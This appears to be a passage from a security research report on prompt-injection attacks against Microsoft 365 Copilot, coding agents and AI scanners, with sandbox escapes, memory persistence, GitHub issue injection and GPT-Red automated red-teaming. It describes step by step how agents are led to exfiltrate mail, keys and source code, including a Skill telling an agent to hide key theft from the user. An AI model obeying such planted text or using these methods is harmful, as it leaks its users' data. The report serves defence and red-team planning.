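| ReLeak (files) | An email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Whatever the user could open | Microsoft's background processing of a saved file | Injection filter; limits on what Microsoft's servers fetch | November 11 |
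| ReLeak (images) | An email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Whatever the user could open | An image request that Bing passed on | Injection filter; limits on what Bing fetches | November 15 |

### Data that left through Microsoft's servers

In the SearchLeak attack, the victim clicked a link to Copilot's real search page, and the link contained a request written by the attacker. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot ran the request as though the victim had typed it. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image. Anti-phishing tools were little help because the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address.

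Copilot's search page submitted the attacker's text as the user's own, so a better model would not have helped, as with the bank chatbot that Mandiant tested. This part of the problem needed a change to the application, such as making the user confirm the text before Copilot runs it.

Two other controls should have stopped the image from loading. Copilot converted each finished answer into harmless plain text, but the browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it requested the image before the conversion began. The page's content security policy also limited which servers could supply images, but it approved every Bing address, and Bing has a feature that fetches an image from any address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server with the stolen title in the address. EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way.

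Email subject lines often contain the one-time codes that services send to confirm a login. Taler writes that the same method could also reach the text of emails, meeting details and any company file that Copilot had indexed for the victim.

The published severity ratings differ. Taler says Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it only 6.5 out of 10 because the victim has to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 on the assumption that no click was necessary. Both accounts of Microsoft's rating may be right, because it publishes a verbal rating as well as a score. The database was wrong about the click, but the attack needs only one, on a real Microsoft address, and state-backed groups already send phishing messages routinely.

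Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* dates Microsoft's fix to early June, before Varonis published its findings on June 15. Within about two months, researchers had found another route through Bing. Cato AI Labs, which discovered EchoLeak under its former name, Aim Labs, reported three new zero-click attacks to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20. Simonovich (2026) published them for Cato in *ReLeak* on December 3.

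Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email") that all three attacks begin with an email that Copilot retrieves when an employee asks an ordinary question. The employee doesn't open the email, click a link or approve anything. In the image attack, Copilot put confidential data into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the data on. SearchLeak sent data out through the same channel but required a click.

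The file attack used Copilot's ability to save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, which it didn't have when it could only output text. Microsoft's servers process each new file in the background. The injected instructions made Copilot save a file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and the servers sent the data out when they processed the file. In Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

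An investigator would find that leak very hard to reconstruct. If it happened to Marta, the buyer at the pump company, her browser would make no request to the attacker, and the data would leave while she wasn't using Copilot. The best evidence inside the company would probably be a saved document with an odd link.

### Breaking out of the sandbox

Language models are unreliable at calculation, so Copilot analyses a spreadsheet by writing a short program and running it in a sandbox. This isolated environment should keep the program away from the internet and from other users. ChatMate escaped from it. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) outlines the escape in plain terms, and *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) gives a technical account. Rubrik Zero Labs, Rubrik's research team, published both.

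Suppose someone posing as a supplier sends Marta a Word document, and she uploads it to Copilot for a summary. The document contains white text on a white background, which she can't see. The attack then goes through five steps:

1. The model follows the hidden text and prepares to run the attacker's code.
2. A safety check refuses code that inspects the sandbox. However, it goes by what the code appears to be for, so Lahav presented the code as part of a harmless task. In rare cases Copilot examined the disguised code first and declined to run it.
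3. The code starts under an account with few privileges. Because of a mistake in file permissions, that account could edit a file that the administrator account runs, and this gave Lahav full control of the sandbox.
4. An internal Azure service accepted requests from inside the sandbox without a login, and it didn't properly check the file names in them. Through this service, Lahav could write files to the server underneath.
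5. That server had internet access, which the sandbox did not. Code running there could open a connection to the attacker.

Some of Microsoft's defences held. Even with full control of the sandbox, Lahav couldn't reach the internet or other Copilot users' sessions from it. The attack had no practical effect at that point, and Lahav put the work aside for about a month before finding out what the internal service could do.

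Copilot's sandbox turned out to be a standard Azure product that anyone can rent, which made the research much easier. Lahav could attack a rented copy with ordinary scripts instead of persuading Copilot to run each command. A state-backed group could do the same for months without touching its target's systems.

Once the connection was open, the attacker could repeatedly prompt the victim's logged-in Copilot, read each complete reply and choose the next prompt, without further action from the victim. Rubrik calls this remote prompt execution. *ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) lists emails, calendar events and files as exposed.

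*Remote Prompt Execution Is a New Vulnerability Class* (Callahan, 2026) accepts Rubrik's claim that this is new. Lahav is more careful and concedes that the underlying loop is closely related to that of an earlier attack, Reprompt. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes how that attack also sent Copilot follow-up instructions that depended on its previous answers. But Reprompt used an internet feature that Copilot was supposed to have, while ChatMate created its own connection from a place that should have had none. Reprompt's published account also doesn't show a person holding an open-ended conversation with the victim's assistant.

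Accounts differ on when Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-32193. Joe Hladik, head of Rubrik Zero Labs, said his team found it in February and Microsoft patched it by mid-March (Villamil, 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*). Callahan dates the patch to Microsoft's June security update. Microsoft may have repaired its own servers in March and published the CVE entry later, since the vulnerability listing *PT-2026-47061* (Positive Technologies, 2026) first appeared on June 5. The listing also reproduces a post by the researcher, who received a $48,000 reward from Microsoft.

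On June 24, PromptArmor reported another way out of a Copilot sandbox. *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a user who asks Cowork to check a contract against a proposal. Cowork does this with a Skill (an add-on made of instructions and scripts) that the user found online. The Skill produces a proper report on the two documents, but one of its scripts also gets around the sandbox's network block, collects commands from the attacker's server, runs them and sends back the results.

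PromptArmor used this loop to list the victim's Outlook messages and copy a complete email thread about a business deal. Pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn, but the script kept running in the background.

The demonstration relied on malicious code the user had installed rather than on a prompt injection, but PromptArmor says an injection could have exploited the same flaw. A spy may still find the Skill more useful, because employees can share Skills within a company. A malicious Skill that really does compare contracts could spread from one buyer to a whole department.

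Cato's third attack made Copilot's code interpreter, which runs its programs, send data directly to an outside server. Antipov notes that Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandboxes where the interpreter runs. This was the third time in a year that researchers had broken the network isolation of a Copilot sandbox, though they used different methods and perhaps not the same sandbox each time. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

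### Instructions that stay in memory

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) combines a data leak with a lasting change to the assistant. Copilot Personal can store facts about its user and use them in later conversations. When a user asked Copilot to summarise an attacker's web page, hidden text on the page made it save the attacker's instruction in this memory, while the user received a normal summary.

The instruction applied to every later conversation. Varonis found that it survived a password change, a forced logout and re-enrolment of the device. The user could find and delete it in the memory settings, although Varonis describes it as permanent. Few people would think to look in those settings, and Varonis says the change leaves no log entry that security tools would flag.

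The data leak used a separate route, a link that opened Copilot and ran the attacker's prompt at once, much as in SearchLeak. The prompt kept running even if the victim closed the tab. Copilot searched the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail and Google Drive, put what it found into a web address and fetched that address. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The request looked like any other that Copilot makes when it fetches a page for a user.

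Varonis learned how to build the link by asking Copilot why such a link couldn't work. Each refusal included a technical explanation, and one explanation revealed an undocumented setting that made prompts run automatically. Microsoft includes this kind of failure in its list of agent failures as "capability disclosure".

Lasting memory is a problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot as well. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers flaws in both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version, with chapters on the office assistant's memory and on attacks that combine persistence with data theft. So a company can't dismiss memory attacks just because CoSnitch affected a consumer product. Microsoft has patched the flaws covered in *Copirate 365*, which are tracked as CVE-2026-24299.

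### Why a patient spy would want more than one leak

An attacker who plants an ordinary prompt injection has to decide what to steal before seeing any of the company's data. An email that tells Copilot to find "the Rotterdam prices" fails if the user's files refer to the Rotterdam supplier only by a code name. The attacker learns little from the failure and has to send another email, which gives somebody another chance to notice the attack.

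With a two-way session, the attacker could start by asking Copilot what Marta has been working on. If the reply includes a project's code name, the attacker could ask who else works on it, then ask for the latest contract. The attacker doesn't need to know where any file is, because Copilot does the searching, and the questions resemble Marta's own. The answers would also help the attacker write a convincing email to one of her colleagues.

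ChatMate has limits that matter to a spy. Marta has to upload the document, and several separate flaws have to be unpatched at the same time. Fiehler describes the channel as a way into a live session, so the attacker may need a new document once that session ends. Fiehler says such an attack would be nearly impossible to detect. That is probably true for the victim's employer, but Microsoft should be able to see its own servers connecting to an unknown address.

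Planting an instruction in the assistant's memory gives an attacker more time, though not control. When a company suspects that someone has broken into an account, it changes the password and ends open sessions. This locks out a thief who depends on the stolen password, but it doesn't remove the instruction, which can take effect without the attacker keeping a server running.

A saved instruction can't send data anywhere without an outbound channel, so closing the channel still prevents theft, but it doesn't prevent deception. In one of Varonis's demonstrations, the altered memory made Copilot say that a known software flaw posed no risk. A group exploiting that flaw would benefit if the company's staff read this advice.

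A red-team test can miss both of these dangers. In the sonar firm's plan, the attack succeeds when one canary number reaches the testers' server, so a single lucky leak would count the same as an open session. The firm could also test whether the testers can use one answer to choose their next request, and whether an instruction planted on Monday still works a week later, after the victim has changed her password and started a new conversation.

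### What each fix closed

Every fix stopped the attack that researchers had reported. It's harder to tell whether they also stopped similar attacks, because Microsoft makes most of these changes on its own servers and doesn't always explain them. In *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, TechRadar couldn't establish how Microsoft had fixed CoSnitch and guessed that Microsoft had instructed Copilot not to explain its safeguards. If that were the whole fix, the link would still work for anyone who already knew about it.

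Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June, but Bing could still carry data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot until November 15. The June fix may have addressed the link or the late clean-up and left Bing alone, or it may have closed one Bing feature and Cato found another. Either way, the dates suggest that Microsoft closed one route but left open the wider class, in which a trusted Microsoft server forwards data to an untrusted one. Microsoft had already seen that class in EchoLeak in 2025.

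The ChatMate repair probably had the widest effect of the sandbox fixes, because the faulty service was part of infrastructure that several Azure products share. But Cowork's sandbox and the code interpreter still leaked later in the year.

New features are part of the explanation. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) points out that as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each ability became another way for data to leave. A fix that stops leaks through images does not stop leaks through files. A company that tested Copilot before Microsoft added file creation would have no result for the route that Cato used, even if the test was thorough.

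Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The repeated failures support this, but published attacks are a poor measure of progress. Researchers publish the attempts that work, so nobody outside Microsoft knows how many failed or whether attacks now take more effort. Lahav found good defences and had to chain separate flaws to get past them. Cato, Varonis, Rubrik and PromptArmor also sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to emphasise remaining flaws.

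The time between report and fix also matters, because an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it until it is fixed. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025 and waited about eight months for the fix. Microsoft took eight weeks to fix the Cowork bypass, four to seven weeks to fix ReLeak's code route, and about three months to fix ReLeak's Bing route. Attackers could plausibly find such flaws independently. Cato's researchers had AI agents write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, and state-backed groups already use AI to look for flaws in other software.

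### Microsoft's defences and its reply

Microsoft's 2025 account of its defences describes a combination of probabilistic controls and deterministic ones, which follow fixed rules, because the model may not resist every injection. The attacks of 2026 tested most of these layers in Copilot. A filter looks for injected instructions in what Copilot reads, and a safety check rejects suspicious code. The deterministic controls include the clean-up of answers, the list of approved image servers and the sandbox. User permissions limit what Copilot can open.

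Faisal reports that the injection filter blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks, and Cato says Copilot couldn't reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. This probably wouldn't surprise Microsoft, which has other layers of defense because filters miss some attacks.

The failures of the deterministic controls weaken Microsoft's account more, because Microsoft prefers these controls. Each one worked only if an assumption about the rest of the system held. The clean-up of answers worked only if the browser waited for it, and the list of approved servers worked only if those servers did not forward data. In ChatMate's case, the sandbox relied on a neighbouring service to reject bad requests.

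Improving the injection filter still isn't a better use of effort, because a filter will always miss some new wording, whereas an engineer can find a false assumption and correct it so that the attack fails every time. But "deterministic" can describe both a rule that blocks one known route and a rule that blocks every route of the same kind, and the first achieves much less.

Microsoft's public reply has been brief. In its advisory on ReLeak, it says customers don't need to do anything because the fixes are on its servers. Antipov reports that the score for the code interpreter flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. According to the subheading of Faisal's article, Microsoft said no customers were affected, but the article itself cites only Cato, which said it knows of no affected customers.

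ReLeak is the name of a research project, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knew of no real attacks. Varonis likewise saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. The available evidence contradicts Fadilpašić's (2026) description of ReLeak, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, as a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

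Neither company can see inside other organisations' Copilot sessions, so their statements can't rule out an unnoticed attack. Microsoft can check more easily, as it could with EchoLeak, because the data stolen in the Bing and file attacks left through its own servers.

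## Coding agents and the theft of source code and credentials

A coding agent reads code and bug reports that strangers wrote, runs commands on a developer's computer, and can often reach the keys the developer uses to log in to other systems. An office assistant such as Marta's mostly leaks what it has retrieved for an answer, but a hijacked coding agent could copy a product's entire source code or install a program that keeps stealing after the agent has stopped. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a study of AI coding editors, notes that earlier work on prompt injection tested what text a model would produce, but not what happens when the model controls a terminal, where developers type commands.

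### A planted issue on GitHub

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a theft that needed no malicious code. Developers keep projects on GitHub in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. GitHub also offers a connector that lets an agent work with them. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models tools. The researchers set up an account with a public repository, containing a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The attack then took four steps:

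1. The attacker filed an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) on the public game, with an instruction inside it.
2. The account's owner asked an agent, Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the game's open issues.
3. The agent read the issue, followed the instruction and opened the owner's private repositories.
4. It put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public game, where anyone could read it.

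The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Every permission worked as configured. GitHub lets anyone file an issue on a public repository. The agent could read the private repositories because the connector works on the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The agent could also open pull requests because the owner could. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but a user can choose "Always Allow", and Invariant Labs says many do. Each of these controls covers a single action, so none covered the whole sequence, in which the agent published private data at a stranger's request.

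GitHub therefore had no bug in the connector to patch. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers could avoid the problem by checking each action before approving it, but that is a lot to ask of someone who uses an agent to save time. Invariant Labs proposes a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have blocked the third step. But developers often need two repositories at once, for example when a program in one depends on a library in the other. The rule also doesn't help when the attacker's text is already inside the private repository, perhaps in a library that someone copied there.

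In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the connector's tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). The scan looks for credentials, so it would probably have let through the salary and most source code.

Invariant Labs shows one successful conversation and gives no success rate, and Claude 4 Opus is now an old model. But the problem persists in newer models. The AI Now Institute got Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running models as recent as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to execute an attacker's commands while the agents were checking a third-party library for security flaws. The injected text was spread through the library's source code, and both agents were in modes that let them work without asking a person about every step.

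### The files around the code

Some project files besides source code affect what a coding agent does. *Beyond source code*, written for Google by Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), sorts them into four groups: files that execute commands, files that instruct the agent, files that connect it to outside services, and files that extend the editor with add-ons. These groups help a tester distinguish prompt injection from ordinary code execution, because only the instruction files depend on a model following them.

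Files that execute commands are the most clearly linked to a state. Many editors can run a command automatically when a developer opens a project and marks it as trusted. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a settings file that used this feature to download and run an attacker's code. The file was part of a supposed coding challenge and closely resembled campaigns that lure IT workers with fake technical tests, which researchers often attribute to North Korea. The non-profit Security Alliance describes a North Korean group that used the same feature to steal developers' data, credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Microsoft (2026) found the same technique in several repositories aimed at developers. These attacks can work even if the victim doesn't use AI, because the editor runs the command.

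An instruction file, by contrast, can be plain English. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found one that was a Skill, the same kind of add-on that broke out of Copilot Cowork's sandbox. Its instructions were to send API keys and settings to an outside server as "maintenance", and to keep this from the user to avoid confusion. The file had circulated for nearly two months without any antivirus engine flagging it. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra don't say whether any agent followed the instructions.

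Another pair of files changed the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, routing them all through an unknown company's server. The developer would see a normal conversation while that server received the prompts and the source code. The model cannot block this attack because the address setting is not part of its input.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Four major coding agents let a marketplace lock a plugin to one reviewed version but never checked that the files they received matched it.

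Reviewing a repository's files won't catch every attack, either. *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN project in which the repository contained no malicious code. While trying to fix an error, Claude Code fetched and ran hostile code that the researchers had stored in a DNS record, part of the internet's address book.

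### TeamPCP and the Shai-Hulud worm

The criminal group TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, has used prompt injection in real attacks, but most of its break-ins have relied on the trust developers place in shared packages. Its best-known malware is Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that steals a developer's login and publishes infected versions of the packages the developer maintains.

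Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* follows the attacks on npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, and on GitHub. It gives enough detail to separate the two kinds of step:

| Date | Ordinary compromise | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| September and November 2025 | Phishing of people who maintain npm packages | None |
| March 2026 | A poisoned copy of the security scanner Trivy, which led to the AI library LiteLLM | None |
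| May 2026 | A faulty build setting in the TanStack project, used to publish infected versions of 42 packages | None |
| June 1–2, 2026 | Takeover of a Red Hat engineer's GitHub account | None |
| June 5, 2026 | Takeover of a contributor's account, used to add four settings files to a Microsoft project | One of the four files, aimed at the coding agent Cursor |
| June 8, 2026 | Takeover of a PyPI maintainer's account | Text telling AI security scanners that the package was clean |

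In the June 5 attack, the other three files ran commands automatically, much like the fake coding challenge. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. The June 8 injection resembles the one in macOS.Gaslight, but it was meant to get a favourable verdict, while Gaslight's was meant to stop the analysis. Zscaler warns that stopping the analysis can be just as useful to an attacker, because some systems treat a file as safe if the scanner refused to examine it. Zscaler doesn't name any scanner that the text fooled.

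Both injections came after May 12, when TeamPCP published the worm's complete source code and offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built with it. Zscaler is confident that TeamPCP was behind the earlier waves but less certain about later attacks, since anyone could have reused the code.

Mandiant says UNC6780 itself used prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants and AI security scanners, as one of more than half a dozen methods it used against AI tools and open-source software. Citing Google's September report, Mitchell (2026) writes in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the group's malware added settings files that pushed assistants into running its scripts. The malware also hid text in code comments to make AI scanners fail or skip the malicious part. Mandiant responded to many of these break-ins and may well have evidence that Zscaler lacks, but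 its short account doesn't explain how it linked the injections to the group.

Phoenix Security says TeamPCP copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories in May 2026 after a GitHub developer ran a poisoned editor extension. This is the group's largest reported theft of source code, and it apparently needed no prompt injection.

None of these sources describes TeamPCP as state-backed. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it a cybercrime group that made money from stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) also reports that the group is financially motivated and sells logins for AI tools to other criminals.

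Australian police charged two men in August 2026 as alleged principal members of what they called a "sophisticated cybercrime syndicate", according to Cluley's *Shai-Hulud hackers*. Police estimate that the attacks compromised more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials. Help Net Security reports in *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* that one of the men is also accused of dealing with the proceeds of crime.

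A state-backed group could still use the published code, and Google expects others to copy the methods. States want this kind of data. Coker reports that a Chinese state group, UNC6508, has been stealing AI research from North American universities and from medical and military institutes, but Coker doesn't mention prompt injection.

### The break-in at a software provider

Mandiant also investigated an attack on an unnamed company that sells software as an online service. The attacker took over a session of an AI coding assistant that was already running on a developer's computer. Mandiant describes what followed:

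1. The assistant recommended an outside package that the attacker had poisoned.
2. The developer or the assistant accepted the recommendation (the account leaves it unclear which), and the package installed a program that steals data.
3. The attacker took GitHub tokens, which let a program act on a user's account, and released Shai-Hulud into about 100 internal repositories.
4. The worm stole passwords and keys from the repositories, along with the source code of the company's products.
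5. The attacker poisoned a package that the company published under its own name, and another employee installed it.

Only the recommendation depended on an AI model. The package, the stolen tokens, the worm and the second infection were all part of an ordinary supply-chain compromise, which would have worked equally well if a colleague had suggested the package.

Even the first step may not have involved prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) points out that Mandiant doesn't say how or when the attacker took over the session. The assistant may have read a planted instruction, but an attacker who already controlled the developer's computer wouldn't have needed one. Mandiant doesn't name the attacker, and the worm's name does little to identify them, because the code is public and no available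 evidence ties this intrusion to the other Shai-Hulud campaigns.

Mandiant recommends checking every package an assistant suggests against a list of approved packages and a checksum, a fingerprint of the genuine file. That would probably have stopped the first infection. The second is harder to stop, because the package came from the company itself and people tend to approve their own company's packages without much thought. Mandiant also advises keeping keys where the assistant's extensions can't read them, which would have limited the damage from either infection.

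### Alibaba Cloud's messages to AI agents

In the cases so far, outsiders planted the text or poisoned the package. In December 2026 a developer reported an injection from a large cloud provider's own servers. The developer had been using an agent to query Alibaba Cloud through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some queries returned a long error message in English, written for the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists what it requested:

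- the user's login name and the email address attached to their code;
- the computer's public internet address and, where relevant, its cloud provider and region;
- the agent's name and model;
- the address of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use.

None of this was necessary to answer the queries. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* ("Alibaba's command-line tool sent agents prompt injection"; Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the message said the request would be refused unless the agent complied, and that complying would unlock later requests.

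The developer checked whether somebody else could have inserted the text. A separate program received the same message over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, and the developer's Mac had no extra certificate that would have let an intruder rewrite the traffic. The message appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba's servers, but they were run on one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

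Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the message. It said the agent's frequent requests had triggered a measure against automated abuse, meant to distinguish suspicious traffic from normal use. It said it would use the details only for security, and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts and to take countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use. Its account does not fully explain why the developer also got the message after a single request, though the earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged the account.

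The developer sent no data, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba hasn't said whether it received any. The Hacker News mentions no state involvement, and Alibaba being a Chinese company is not evidence of it.

The message was still an indirect injection. According to Cornelißen, the agent was supposed to send the details to an address on Alibaba's own domain, so a rule limiting the agent to approved domains would have allowed the transfer, as in Mandiant's test with GitHub. A valid certificate wouldn't have helped either, because it proves only who sent the text.

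### Emulating a state that wants source code

Suppose the sonar firm also writes the software that interprets its sonar signals. It keeps this code in private repositories and maintains one small public library. Its developers use a coding agent on both. The firm would first put a file with a canary number in a private repository. A red team imitating a state-backed group could then file an issue on the public library, which requires only a GitHub account. The attack would succeed if the number appeared in a public pull request or on the red team's server.

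The developers should keep their usual approval settings during the test. If half of them have chosen "Always Allow", a test in which everyone checks each action won't reflect how the firm works.

The software provider's case suggests a second test that starts later in the attack. The control team lets the red team steer one developer's assistant, and the red team checks whether the firm installs a package that the assistant recommends. The package should be harmless, only report that it ran, and be kept in a private repository, because strangers could install it from PyPI. The testers should repeat the test with a human colleague making the recommendation. If the firm installs the package both times, it has a problem with how it approves packages, and a more resistant model won't solve it.

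For a third test, the team can copy Alibaba's message with a test service that answers the agent's queries and asks for details about the agent and its work, which would help a spy plan the next step. A state could learn some of these details without asking. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that the published system prompts of products such as Cursor and Devin show how their tools are set up. The firm can therefore give the testers the standard prompt of its coding product at the start. The testers can then reasonably try to steal the instructions that the firm has added.

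The red team shouldn't copy the worm, because a self-spreading program could spread beyond the firm and doesn't match how a state-backed attacker would work. TeamPCP wanted as many credentials as it could sell, so it infected packages that thousands of companies use, and researchers noticed. A state-backed group that wants one firm's sonar code would probably copy one repository slowly and touch nothing else.

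Such a group would also want to get back in later. The team can plant a canary access token, a fake key that raises an alarm when anyone uses it, and measure how long the firm takes to notice and cancel it. It can also make a harmless change to the agent's standing instructions and see who finds it. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a real example called Haiou, an add-on that jailbreaks Codex and changed the agent's standing instructions so that a simple greeting produced an advertisement. Check Point, which discovered Haiou, saw no theft of company data, and Claude Code recognised a similar attempt and declined. An instruction to favour one particular package would be harder to notice than an advertisement and might stay in place for months.

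## GPT-Red and automated attackers

The red team in the sonar firm's test is allowed to send only 40 emails, but it can practice on a separate copy of the assistant as often as it likes. A state-backed group can do the same, and a state can pay for far more practice attacks than a few human testers could write.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize pool. In about three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant an injection that would make an agent do something harmful, usually without any sign of it in the agent's final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

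If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 40 emails would give an attacker about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and 1,000 rehearsals would make at least one success almost certain. In practice, the chance varies by scenario, since people broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

A company can't hold a contest every time it changes its assistant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that took almost 2,000 people to produce 1.8 million attempts. Skilled attackers are also scarce. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, four of the five most reusable attack templates each came from a single person, and one of those four templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

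A model can write attacks faster than people can, but early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work, according to OpenAI. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared automated search with human attackers on a selection of published defences. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the humans together succeeded in all of them.

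The same researchers showed that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection. The developers of Meta-SecAlign, a defence trained this way, had reported that only 2% of attacks on a standard benchmark succeeded, but a search that adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time. In older work on image classifiers, the only training that gave meaningful protection used new attacks generated against the model as it learned.

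OpenAI had a system of this kind by December 2025. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that could test each injection on a simulated copy of the company's browser agent. The attacking model could also read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. One email it wrote made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

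### How GPT-Red learns to attack

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward, to train GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 that writes prompt injections. This training used about as much computing as the same stage for OpenAI's recent main models.

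GPT-Red trains in two prompt-injection settings. In the direct setting, a developer's message gives the defending model a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and GPT-Red tries to make the model break that rule by writing a message with less authority than the developer's. In the indirect setting, the defender is an agent working on a task, and GPT-Red can change one thing the agent reads, such as the body of an email, part of a web page or a file. GPT-Red can't change anything with special authority, such as the user's standing instructions.

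OpenAI builds most of the scenarios from tasks it already uses to teach its models ordinary skills. These tasks include web research, coding, and work with Gmail and Google Calendar. For example, when an agent is about to read an email, the training software interrupts it and lets GPT-Red edit the text first. As OpenAI adds tasks to train new abilities, it can turn those into attack scenarios too.

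A round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The software picks a task, a defending model and a place for the injection. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending an API key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the text it may change. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises, within a limited number of tries.
3. It submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by altering text a real attacker couldn't reach, and these earn nothing.
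4. The defender reads the final attack and continues with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. The software updates both models.

The defender has to finish the task because an agent that refused to read any email would be safe and useless.

In this method, called self-play, each model improves by competing with the other. In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate rose when the attacker found a new trick and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. The defender also became more resistant than one trained against an unchanging attacker.

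Some of the strongest attacks appeared only late in training. One kind imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. Ye and colleagues discovered this attack independently, and it fits their finding that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds.

### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Gray Swan's contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the original targets. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, but much better when it could try attacks on the defender first. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from testing its attacks beforehand, and part from its training.

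The gap between GPT-Red and the human attackers may be smaller than the figures of 84% and 13% suggest. GPT-5.1 joined the contest only for the last wave, so people had less time to attack it than most other models. The announcement also describes the measure as a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues call it an average success rate, so it is unclear how the 13% counts repeated attempts by different people. They also caution that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

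In a test closer to corporate espionage, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios it hadn't trained on. On average over three runs of each attacker, the ordinary GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress.

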